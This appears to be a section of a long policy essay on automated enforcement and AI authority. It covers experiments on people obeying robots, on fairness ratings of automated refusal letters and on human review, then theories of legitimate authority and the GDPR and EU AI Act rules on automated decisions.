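In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues asked 60 people to practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images before a test. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, either beside them or on a screen. The first four times participants asked to move on to the test, the coach told them, with increasing firmness, to keep practising. The fifth request ended the practice. People practised for about 21.5 minutes with the human coach and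 just under 10 minutes with either robot, but they worked just as accurately for the robots. A second study with 91 US Air Force cadets also found less compliance with robots than with a human, even though cadets are used to following orders.

Other researchers have adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, but the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*.

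*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes an experiment in Poland in which either a human or a humanoid robot gave the instructions. Science in Poland reports that 90 per cent of participants in each group pressed all ten switches and that two people in each group refused. This implies only about 20 people per group, so the true rates could differ by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. The 90 per cent is also not comparable with Milgram's 65 per cent. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) also reports 90 per cent in a similar experiment with a human in charge, where the tenth switch was only 150 volts.

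In another Polish experiment, people worked under either a robot or a human supervisor. SWPS University, where the experiment took place, reports an obedience rate of 63 per cent for the robot and 75 per cent for the human. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

| Experiment | What obeying meant | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haring and colleagues | Practising after asking to stop | 21.5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
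| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving all ten shocks | 90% | 90% |
| SWPS University | Doing assigned work | 75% | 63% |

So people obeyed robots to a considerable extent, but usually less than they obeyed humans. This may be partly because they care less about being judged by a machine. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people worried less about being judged by an AI supervisor, which helped explain why they followed its advice less. Among the 40 people with a robot coach in the first study by Haring and colleagues, the more conscientious ones practised for longer, but a desire to get on with others made no detectable difference.

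If the difference is that robots don't embarrass people, it may hardly matter for enforcement. Drivers slow down for a camera because of the fine, and none of the robots could punish anyone.

The robots also had the backing of a university, so participants who obeyed a robot in a laboratory may have been obeying the scientists who put it there. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, in which 43.6 per cent of participants gave the maximum shock, and found that the experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that affected obedience.

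Behaviour matched stated attitudes only loosely. Robots get the worst ratings of any kind of AI in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, yet most Polish participants gave shocks when a robot told them to. The two findings involve different people and different questions, but Milgram had already found that people badly underestimate how obedient others will be. Surveys that ask people whether they would obey a machine will therefore probably underestimate how many would.

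One of Choi and Chao's experiments did connect opinions with behaviour in the same people. They told 218 students that either an AI or a research assistant had found their performance on a clicking task unsatisfactory, and that they had to do five more rounds of practice. Students thought the AI was fairer than the research assistant, and those who thought the decision-maker was fairer scored higher in the final round. This indirect link does not establish that the AI group as a whole did better.

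### Hypothetical cases, paid participants and novelty

The most that any participant lost in these experiments was about five extra rounds of clicking, and most lost nothing. Those asked about a dismissal could consider it calmly because their own jobs were not at risk. Hypothetical cases also seem to exaggerate dislike of machines, since Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies. Only 67 of their 440 results were about behaviour.

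The participants were also unusual. Many were students or members of online panels, and 23 of the 39 studies in the review by Starke and colleagues took place in the United States. Martin and Waldman accepted only people whose previous work on Mechanical Turk had an approval rate above 95 per cent. This is a sensible way to get careful answers, but it selects people who are comfortable online and used to being judged favourably. Such a sample would not include someone who never saw a Centrelink letter because it went to an old online account.

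Ratings may also reflect how unfamiliar an idea is. Someone asked in 2018 about an algorithm that dismisses employees had probably never encountered one, and surprise may have partly shaped their answer. If so, the recent decline in aversion may be due to familiarity, and resistance to AI officials might fade as people get used to dealing with them. But AI also became far more capable over the same years, which could equally explain the decline. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by giving new participants each year the same vignettes, with the same description of what the system can do.

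## Reasons, discretion and human review

Most experiments on attitudes to algorithms compare a bare decision by a human with the same decision by a machine. Real officials can also explain a decision, make an exception or review the case. A simple machine like a speed camera can't do any of these things, so people have to do them.

An explanation gives the rule and the facts that led to the result in a particular case, without changing it. An exception departs from what the rule normally requires because something about the case is unusual, and discretion is the power to make exceptions. Human review, or a second look, is a fresh check by someone who can change the decision.

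Suppose a camera records a car at 58 kilometres per hour in a 40 zone. A notice that gives the time, place, measured speed and limit explains the fine. If the driver was taking an injured child to hospital, an official might make an exception and cancel the fine. If the camera misread the number plate, a second look should show that the fined driver was not speeding.

Whether someone needs a review or an exception depends on what went wrong. The security guard in the Robodebt case needed a review because his debt was false. A Dutch parent who forgot to sign a childcare contract needed an exception because she had broken the rule. Both needed an explanation, if only to know what to ask for.

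### Five versions of a refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested explanations on 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read three cases in which an authority turns down a request. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asks to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A mother applies for a place at three bilingual nurseries near her home. A business psychology graduate applies for a master's degree in psychology.

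About half the participants saw letters signed "Yours sincerely, Meyer". The other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of explanation. In the nursery case, these were:

- No reasons: the letter contained only the refusal.
- Empty explanation: the authority had allocated places under the "applicable regulations".
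- General rule: places depended on the capacity of the nurseries the parent had chosen.
- Cause: the general rule, plus the fact that those nurseries had no free places.
- Counterfactual (what would have changed the result): the general rule, plus the information that the mother could have got an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each explanation raised the average compared with giving no reasons, and the fairness gap that remained between the signed and automated letters.

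| Explanation | Increase for signed letter | Increase for automated letter | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty explanation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Cause | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

When the letters gave no reasons, the signed letter scored 0.58 points higher than the automated one. Giving the cause raised the signed letter's score by 0.82 and the automated letter's by 1.21. The automated letter gained 0.39 more, cutting the gap to 0.19. The margin of error on that 0.39 is about 0.25 either way, so the true effect could be to close anywhere from a quarter of the gap to all of it.

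Giving a reason mattered more than signing the letter. An automated letter that gave the cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. People may suspect a machine of ignoring individual circumstances and be reassured by a reason specific to the case, but the experiment did not test this.

Giving reasons did not make people happy with the refusals. Automated letters that stated the cause still averaged only about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. The gap that remained when the cause was given was 0.06 points for the university application, 0.18 for the asylum seeker and 0.26 for the nursery. Only the nursery gap was statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real gap of 0.18.

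A more serious limitation is that every reason in the experiment supported the decision. The graduate, for example, had eight credits in biological psychology and needed ten. A good explanation can reduce acceptance of a bad decision. If Centrelink had told Robodebt recipients that it had only averaged their income, they would probably have been angrier, but they would also have known what was wrong.

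A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered a model's output. Such explanations are popular for learned models because developers can often find such a change even when they can't trace how the model reached its output. But Henning and Langenbach warn that there may be many such changes, that some may be beyond the person's control, and that a truthful explanation may expose an unlawful criterion. For example, a parent in the Netherlands in 2016 might have learned that her risk score would have been lower if she had been a Dutch citizen.

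German administrative law lets authorities leave out the reasons for some automated decisions. Judging by this experiment, giving reasons helps most with these decisions.

### Explanations that explain nothing

Applicants learned nothing useful from the reference to "applicable regulations", since a public authority is always supposed to follow the regulations. The reference still raised ratings by 0.40 points for signed letters and 0.30 for automated ones. It did not narrow the gap between them, and the apparent widening from 0.58 to 0.68 could easily be chance.

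In the university case, a signed letter with the empty explanation did about as well as one with a specific reason. The letters with real reasons also quoted a long admissions rule, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that its length may have put readers off. If so, an authority that gives more information can be rated lower than one that gives almost none.

Readers may have taken the phrase as an assurance that the decision was not arbitrary. Relying on that assurance is reasonable if it is true, but they had no way to check. Centrelink could have put the same phrase in its debt notices, even though the law did not allow debts based on averaging.

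Henning and Langenbach conclude that public agencies can benefit from even very limited explanations, which are easy to automate. That is correct if the aim is a higher fairness rating, but the rating doesn't measure whether explanations help people find mistakes. A better test of that would put errors in some of the letters and count how many readers noticed them.

### Explaining the whole system

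An authority can also explain how its system treats everyone. Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, studied this kind of explanation at a laboratory in Munich, where 148 people, mostly students, played a game for real money in groups of four. In each round, one player could send money to another, the experimenters doubled it, and the second player chose how much to return. The fair amount to return was the one that left both players with the same total.

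In two versions of the experiment, players started with a grade of A, and the system could lower it as far as E if they returned less than the fair amount. The transparent version also showed players their exact score and how many points it took to lose a grade, while the opaque version showed only the grade. A third version showed no grades and only reminded unfair players to be fair.

Players rated the transparent system as more legitimate than the opaque one (3.78 against 3.50 on a five-point scale) and as more procedurally just (4.14 against 3.77). The difference in legitimacy was statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weak because the test was one-sided and each group had about 50 people.

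Transparency also seemed to make these opinions depend less on people's own experience. In the opaque version, people who had enjoyed their experience were much more likely to think the system was just, but in the transparent version this link was weak and not statistically significant. Knowing the rules may have helped people judge them separately from their own results. That would be valuable in enforcement, where almost every decision goes against the person who receives it.

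But among players in the transparent version, those who felt more controlled by the system said they would return less money in future. There was no such link in the opaque version. Players did not feel significantly more controlled when the system was transparent. The researchers suggest that transparency makes people more aware of how a system collects their data.

This evidence is tentative because it relies on correlations and one hypothetical question about future behaviour, and it does not establish that transparency reduced compliance overall. The conflict is still plausible, because a photograph of a driver holding a phone explains a fine very well but also reminds the driver that the camera photographs the front seats of every passing car.

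### The case against punishing every breach

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them imperfectly. Legislatures wrote these laws expecting enforcement to be expensive and officers to show some leniency. Automation removes both limits even though the law stays the same.

Suppose the fine for speeding is $100 and police catch one offence in 200. Each offence then costs the driver 50 cents on average. If cameras catch every offence, the average cost rises to $100, so habitual minor speeding is punished 200 times as heavily even though the wording of the law is the same.

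Hartzog and colleagues recommend that when an agency automates part of the enforcement process, it keep people working in another part. People should review the evidence if machines detect offences, check the decisions if machines also decide cases, and hear appeals if machines impose penalties. Hartzog and colleagues consider the resulting delay and expense useful because they limit how much punishment the state can impose.

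They argue partly that no rule can fit every situation, a point they trace to Plato. The law already recognises this in the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm, such as a driver rushing a patient to hospital. They also argue that people should be free to choose to obey, and that some social progress has depended on people breaking unjust laws. This last argument is much stronger for protest than for speeding, because few speeding drivers are trying to change the law.

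The National Academies observe that if drivers widely disregard a speed limit, attempts to enforce it will produce more violations than police, prosecutors and courts can handle. This has long given authorities a practical reason to set limits that most drivers accept. That reason is weaker when a computer prints and posts the fines, although mass appeals could still overwhelm the courts.

However, the argument for inefficiency fails to distinguish between two kinds of leniency. An officer who lets a driver off after hearing about an emergency has exercised judgement, whereas a driver who escapes because no officer was on that road has just been lucky. This kind of luck doesn't help a driver who has a good excuse but gets caught. A legislature that finds full enforcement too harsh could instead reduce the fine or raise the limit, which would help everyone equally.

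Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that consistent automated decisions can reduce bias and abuse of discretion. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials used their discretion against whole groups of parents. A hardship clause gives officials a narrower power because it only lets them reduce a penalty, although they could still use it to favour some groups over others.

Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2015 Hartzog and colleagues could describe automated systems as fixed programs that couldn't take account of context. A current language model could assess a driver's excuse, though whether it should have the power to cancel the fine is a separate question.

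### Turning a speed limit into code

Even without exceptions, a speed limit leaves much to decide. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets, using the same speed data from an hour-long commute. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues put the number of tickets possible for that one trip at more than 500.

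The programmers disagreed partly because a sensor takes readings continuously, whereas a police officer usually measures a car once. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a car travels at 53 mph in a 50 mph zone for five minutes. The table shows how many tickets the driver would get under three reasonable-sounding rules.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit is an offence | 300 |
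| Each unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit is an offence | 0 |

The statute does not settle which of these is right, because its drafters never had to consider the question. The programmers also had to decide whether more time over the limit made an offence more serious.

The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, with no legal training, and their inexperience probably explains some of the variation. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave others a detailed specification that a lawyer had checked. A real traffic authority would presumably also give its contractor a specification and notice if a commuter got 500 tickets.

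The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real systems would behave so absurdly. It is better evidence for Bovens and Zouridis's point that designers have to interpret even a law as simple as a speed limit. Drivers may never find out which interpretation the designers chose.

### Tolerances as built-in leniency

Designers can build some leniency into a machine. Ars Technica reports that most American police officers let drivers exceed the speed limit by 5 to 10 miles per hour before considering a ticket. A camera can have a similar tolerance, and there are good technical reasons for one. In the law-as-code experiment, for example, the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

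A tolerance is itself a rule, though, not a form of discretion. It takes account of how much a driver exceeded the limit but not why. With a tolerance of 10 miles per hour, a driver who is 8 over because he is late for golf pays nothing, while one who is 15 over because her passenger is having a heart attack is fined. A tolerance would address Doug Ford's complaint about tickets for driving a few kilometres per hour too fast, but not many British drivers' wish for an officer who would consider their circumstances.

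Tolerances have an advantage over a lenient officer because they apply equally to every driver, while an officer's leniency may depend on a driver's age, accent or race. If the authority publishes the tolerance, everyone can see how lenient it is, but drivers may then treat the higher figure as the real limit. Keeping the figure secret may lead more drivers to stay near the posted limit, but it prevents the public from debating the rule that decides who is fined.

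The two kinds of leniency can work together. A camera can ignore small excesses automatically, and an official can consider emergencies on appeal. This costs much less than having an officer question every driver, but an emergency is considered only if the driver appeals.

### Four levels of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how much it matters whether a human takes a large or small part in an automated decision, using 1,598 Americans recruited online. The participants read about police deciding which areas of a city to patrol, a school choosing its pupils and an immigration service deciding where to place refugees. They rated each procedure from 1 to 7 without knowing any of its decisions.

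The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four procedures. In the first, a human decided without a computer. In the second, a computer assessed the case and a human always analysed it too. In the third, the human usually relied on the computer and only sometimes analysed the case separately. In the fourth, the computer decided and no human could override it.

| Procedure | Policing | School | Refugees | Average |
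|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Computer, with human analysis every time | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Computer, with occasional human analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Computer alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants preferred the combination of a computer and a thorough human, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They thought a computer deciding alone would be about as accurate as a human, so accuracy does not explain why they disliked that procedure. But the dislike was mild, since every procedure scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

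On average, the computer alone scored 0.25 points below the human alone. Adding a human who only sometimes analysed the case raised the score by 0.20 points, surprisingly closing about four fifths of the gap. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The pattern varied by setting. For school admissions, occasional analysis recovered only about a third of the difference, and participants clearly preferred a human admissions board. For policing, there was no difference to recover, because participants rated a human officer no higher than the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers.

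The best-rated procedure also saves no labour, since a human still does the whole analysis. For Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in one year. These would require roughly 1,800 full-time staff if an official spent four hours on each, but fewer than 80 at ten minutes each. An agency that wants to advertise human review therefore has a strong financial reason to choose the ten-minute review.

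### A hearing before an algorithm

A review is more useful if the person affected can give new information first. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, compared human and algorithmic judges in three kinds of case: a consumer refund, release on bail before trial and a prison sentence. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that people thought the human judge was fairer. According to Henning and Langenbach, the study also indicates that a right to a hearing can make automated decisions seem fairer.

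Researchers disagree about whether people want voice for control over the result or as a sign of their standing. An algorithm that can understand their evidence and change the decision could give them control, but it should do much less to signal their standing. A benefit from hearings before an algorithm therefore slightly favours the control explanation. But participants were judging a described case, and people who have actually told a machine about a deeply painful experience might feel differently.

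### When review is only nominal

Nominal review means that a human formally approves a decision but rarely examines it. The experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggests that the public may value such review highly. The evidence is indirect, because the occasional analysis in their third procedure was thorough and they told participants it was infrequent. An agency that claims to check every case but barely looks might be rated even better, because people would believe the claim.

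Reviewers tend to trust the machine too much. Hartzog and colleagues quote the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who reports that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead reviewers to treat a suggested answer as final. An automated result is even harder to dispute when it comes without reasons, as the Dutch risk scores did.

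The results of human review vary widely. Queensland's reviewers reject most of the phone-camera cases the software flags, whereas many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong despite some staff involvement.

The share of decisions that reviewers change is hard to interpret without knowing how many were wrong to begin with. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 automated decisions and change ten, or 1 per cent. In the first office, only those ten were wrong, so the reviewers caught every error. In the second, 200 were wrong and the reviewers missed 190.

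Changing more decisions on review does not always improve them, because human reviewers can add bias as well as remove errors. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Green and Chen on pre-trial bail, in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation to the disadvantage of Black defendants and to the advantage of white ones.

Officials may fail to catch a mistake in time even when many of them are involved. Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. Prosecutors had brought the charges, and jails in two states held her for more than five months before a judge dismissed the case on Christmas Eve. Many people had a chance to question the evidence before the dismissal, though one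 case cannot show how common such failures are.

A legal right to a human decision does little good unless the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject the machine's result. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they correct. If they corrected only one in ten, the public would have good reason to stop placing extra trust in human review.

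## Who has the right to issue the order

Careful reviewers can make sure a fine is correct, but they can't give anyone the right to impose it. Suppose a man attaches an accurate speed camera to his garden fence and sends a reasonable bill to everyone who speeds past. Nobody has to pay, even if every bill is right about the car, the speed and the limit.

### Power and authority

If a man had friends who could force drivers to pay, he would have power over the drivers but no authority. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you, and authority as the right to exercise that power.

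The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates being justified in enforcing orders from being able to create duties by giving them. The first can exist without the second. An army may lawfully hold a captured enemy soldier, for example, yet few people think the soldier has a duty not to escape. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour claims more than a right to enforce it. It also claims that drivers now have a duty to obey the limit because the legislature set it, and a duty not to obstruct the police who enforce it.

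Where an ordinary speed camera is used, drivers' duty to keep to the limit comes from the legislature, or from a road authority that the legislature has allowed to set limits. An agency demands the money, also under powers from the legislature. The camera measures the car's speed. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A speed camera is at most a theoretical authority on how fast a car was going, since drivers still have to keep to the limit if it breaks down.

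### Two cameras

Suppose a camera enforces a posted limit of 50 km/h on a street. Now suppose an AI system instead sets a limit for each driver every morning, based on their driving record, sleep, tyres and the weather. A nurse coming off a night shift gets 38 km/h, and the driver behind her gets 54. The same camera fines either driver if they exceed their own limit.

The roadside equipment is the same in both cases, but only the second is a clear case of AI authority, because there the machine's output creates the duty. If the nurse drives at 45, the only standard she breaks is the one the system set for her that day.

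A defender could argue that the second camera also exercises the legislature's authority, provided a law requires drivers to obey the number. Legislatures often delegate decisions, and on some motorways software already lowers the limit when traffic builds up. But everyone on that stretch of road gets the same limit, and engineers can state the rule for lowering it.

How much the legislature has decided depends on how specific the law is. If the law contains a table that takes 10 km/h off the limit for anyone with a recent conviction, the system only looks up the answer, and the second camera is not very different from the first. If the law just requires "a safe speed", the developers and their training data determine almost entirely what that means. It would also be difficult for that version to meet Lazar's standards for using power properly, which require that people know the rules in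 advance, that the rules treat like cases alike, and that anyone facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and mount a defence.

### Raz and authority as a service

The best case for the second camera comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who saw authority as a service to the people under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "normal justification thesis" holds that one person normally has authority over another if treating the first person's orders as binding would help the other comply with the reasons that already apply to them better than trying to follow those reasons directly. Drivers already have reasons not to hit anyone and to get to work on time. If the nurse is too tired to notice how tired she is, she may act on those reasons better by keeping to 38 than by judging for herself.

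Raz added that orders should be based on the reasons people already have and should replace their own weighing of those reasons. The nurse gets little benefit from the number if she treats it as one consideration among many, because she is then still relying on her tired judgement.

Raz's test applies person by person. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 drivers would choose safer speeds by following the system and 100 very good drivers would choose worse ones. The system would then have authority over only the 900, however many crashes it prevented overall. He accepted results of this kind and doubted that states have all the authority they claim. The need for coordination might give the system authority over the other 100 if it set a common limit, because traffic is safer when cars move at similar speeds, but the second camera gives every car a different limit.

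Raz's test also compares obeying an authority with using one's own judgement, not with obeying a different authority. A published limit and a personal one could both pass, and the test alone does not settle which one binds the driver.

Stephen Darwall objected that someone does not gain authority over people just because they would do better by following him. A client might make more money by doing whatever her financial adviser recommends, but the adviser can't demand that she do it, and she does not owe him an explanation if she refuses. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow an order even if whoever gave it has no right to be obeyed. He also thought that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. That would rule out letting an AI system choose people's friends, even if it chose better ones. This second argument does not help the nurse much,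 since her speed endangers other people.

Thomas Christiano's counterexample is harder to answer. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a weapons factory. He accepts because he is so bad at the job that production will suffer, and he can best keep it low by staying in the job and following orders. Raz's test seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. Some of Raz's defenders add conditions, such as that an authority must be trustworthy. Under such a condition, an AI system would not have authority merely because it gave good orders.

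### Why being right is not enough

Democratic theorists reject the inference that making good decisions gives someone a right to rule. Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy" in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He asks the expert "what makes you boss?" even though he accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that, as a justification for authority, "because I know best", if true, is much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". Estlund holds that expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Caplan thought this came close to assuming that democracy is right.

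The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a less circular defence of majority rule. People who disagree about justice must still live under one set of laws, and a vote gives each of them an equal say in what those laws are. Someone who ignores the result because they think they know better claims a bigger say than everyone else. On this view, the majority's decision binds because of how people made it, even when a wiser decision was available.

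People who disagree about politics also disagree about which experts to trust. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens would therefore have reason to follow different experts, if any, so no single expert would have authority over all of them. The same problem might arise with AI systems if voters of different parties came to trust different models.

None of this rules out the second camera. If it saved lives, a legislature would have a strong reason to adopt it, but the authority would come from the legislature's decision. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) takes the same view of private companies. Lazar argues that Facebook's oversight board, which rules on disputes over what people may post, lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

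Raz and the democrats may also be right about different kinds of institution. Some democratic theorists think that an elected assembly has authority in its own right, while agencies and courts have it largely as instruments for carrying out the assembly's decisions. Performance is a sensible test for an instrument, so it suits the first camera, which applies a limit, better than the second, which sets one.

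### Rule by algorithm

A legislature could vote for a system that nobody understands. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that this would undermine the legitimacy of government. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

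He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them.

Danaher argues that people whom the state coerces should be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, and that knowing its rough purpose, such as catching tax evaders, is not enough. He sees three obstacles: secrecy, learned models that even their developers can't interpret, and the way programs are built on top of other programs. Language models have since become good at producing reasons in plain words, but those reasons may not be the ones that led to the output.

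Danaher does not recommend getting rid of these systems. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evasion, and carefully designed ones may be less biased than officials. He thinks governments must weigh these gains against the loss of understanding, and he is pessimistic about getting the gains without the loss.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity is not what makes a government illegitimate. Secret government by humans is wrong because it leads them to violate duties they owe the public, and an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. The paper concludes that critics need a different argument against algocracy. This is a good point about a machine that rules alone, but in every scheme in use today an agency chose the machine and still owes the public those duties, so opacity remains a reason to object to what the agency is doing.

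### Lazar's duty to explain

Lazar connects explanation to authority more directly. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. She may be a constable, but she can't prove it. Lazar argues that she has no authority over you, because authority exists only if people can find out who has it.

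He concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. For this, the citizen needs to know which rule the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the decision, but doesn't need a technical account of how the model works. A refusal that cites only the "applicable regulations" fails this test, even though such phrases raise fairness ratings.

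Lazar thinks that governments owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community, not only to the person fined. This helps him answer the objection that people will cheat a system if they know how it works, which was the Dutch state's reason for keeping SyRI secret. The government could explain the system to elected representatives in private. But private oversight depends on officials telling the truth, and a senior Robodebt official misled the Ombudsman.

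Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over an inferior one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in trials and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Neither condition holds reliably in government. When a judge keeps someone in jail because an algorithm predicts a new offence, nobody can check what that person would have done if free. A camera's speed reading is much more like the drug, since engineers can test the camera against a known speed. That is a reason to tolerate some ignorance of how a camera's electronics work, but not of how an AI system chose the nurse's limit.

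Critics also point out that human officials often don't know why they decided as they did. Lazar answers that an office can show what procedure and evidence it used without knowing anyone's private motives, and he would hold a machine to the same standard.

### Why popularity cannot settle the question

People can accept an authority that has no right to command them. If Lazar's litter constables wore convincing uniforms, most people would probably obey them. Robodebt was unlawful, yet more than a third of Australians approved of how the government ran it, even at the height of the outcry.

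Ontario's cameras had become unpopular, but drivers still owed their earlier fines after the ban because the legislature had authorised the cameras when those fines were issued.

Support also changes too easily to be a test of whether a city has the right to fine drivers. In Ralph's American experiment, reading one short text was enough to raise support, and a city's right can't depend on what drivers have just read.

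Paying a fine does not show that a driver accepts a machine's authority to issue it, because the driver may be paying only to avoid a larger penalty. The argument that payment shows acceptance resembles John Locke's theory of tacit consent, which holds that people agree to a government by staying in its territory. David Hume objected that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

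On democratic accounts, a vote can create or remove authority, as Arizona's vote to restrict cameras did, but only because it is a fair procedure with a definite result. A poll finding the same percentage would not change anyone's rights. The philosopher Anna Stilz argues that political institutions must also in some way reflect the judgements of the people under them. If she is right, lasting and widespread rejection of AI officials would count against their right to rule, but widespread acceptance would not be enough to establish it.

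### What the law requires

An agency usually needs a statute before it can let a computer decide. Australia's social security law allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the department head's own. That provision determines whose decision it is, but not whether the decision is lawful, and no statute allowed Centrelink to prove a debt by averaging. German law is stricter, and lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A fixed speeding fine could qualify, but choosing a safe speed for the nurse probably could not.

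Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments can use the last exception, so Article 22 often allows them to automate decisions if they pass a proper statute. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A government may therefore still be subject to the rule even if an official signs off on a risk score.

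Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not entitle them to a human decision or a different result.

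The two rights cover different machines. The table applies them to three of the earlier cases, as if each had arisen under current EU law with all the rules in effect.

| Case | Article 22 (automated decision) | Article 86 (explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt notice | Yes | Probably not, because it used no AI |
| Dutch childcare risk score | If officials relied on it heavily | Probably |
| Queensland phone camera | Not if an officer really decides | Unclear |

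Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it, partly to make the contract exception easier to use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a separate measure that amended the AI Act in July 2026 but not the GDPR.

The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) also lists a grace period for people's right to be told that a high-risk system is being used on them.

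It is less clear whether people can already demand an explanation. According to the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk rules, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. An agency could answer that no system officially counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. In practice, people may have to wait until December 2027, and those who don't know that an AI system was involved are unlikely to ask.

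The delay has not satisfied critics of the high-risk rules either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the rules demand too much and that the EU has postponed them without fixing them.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

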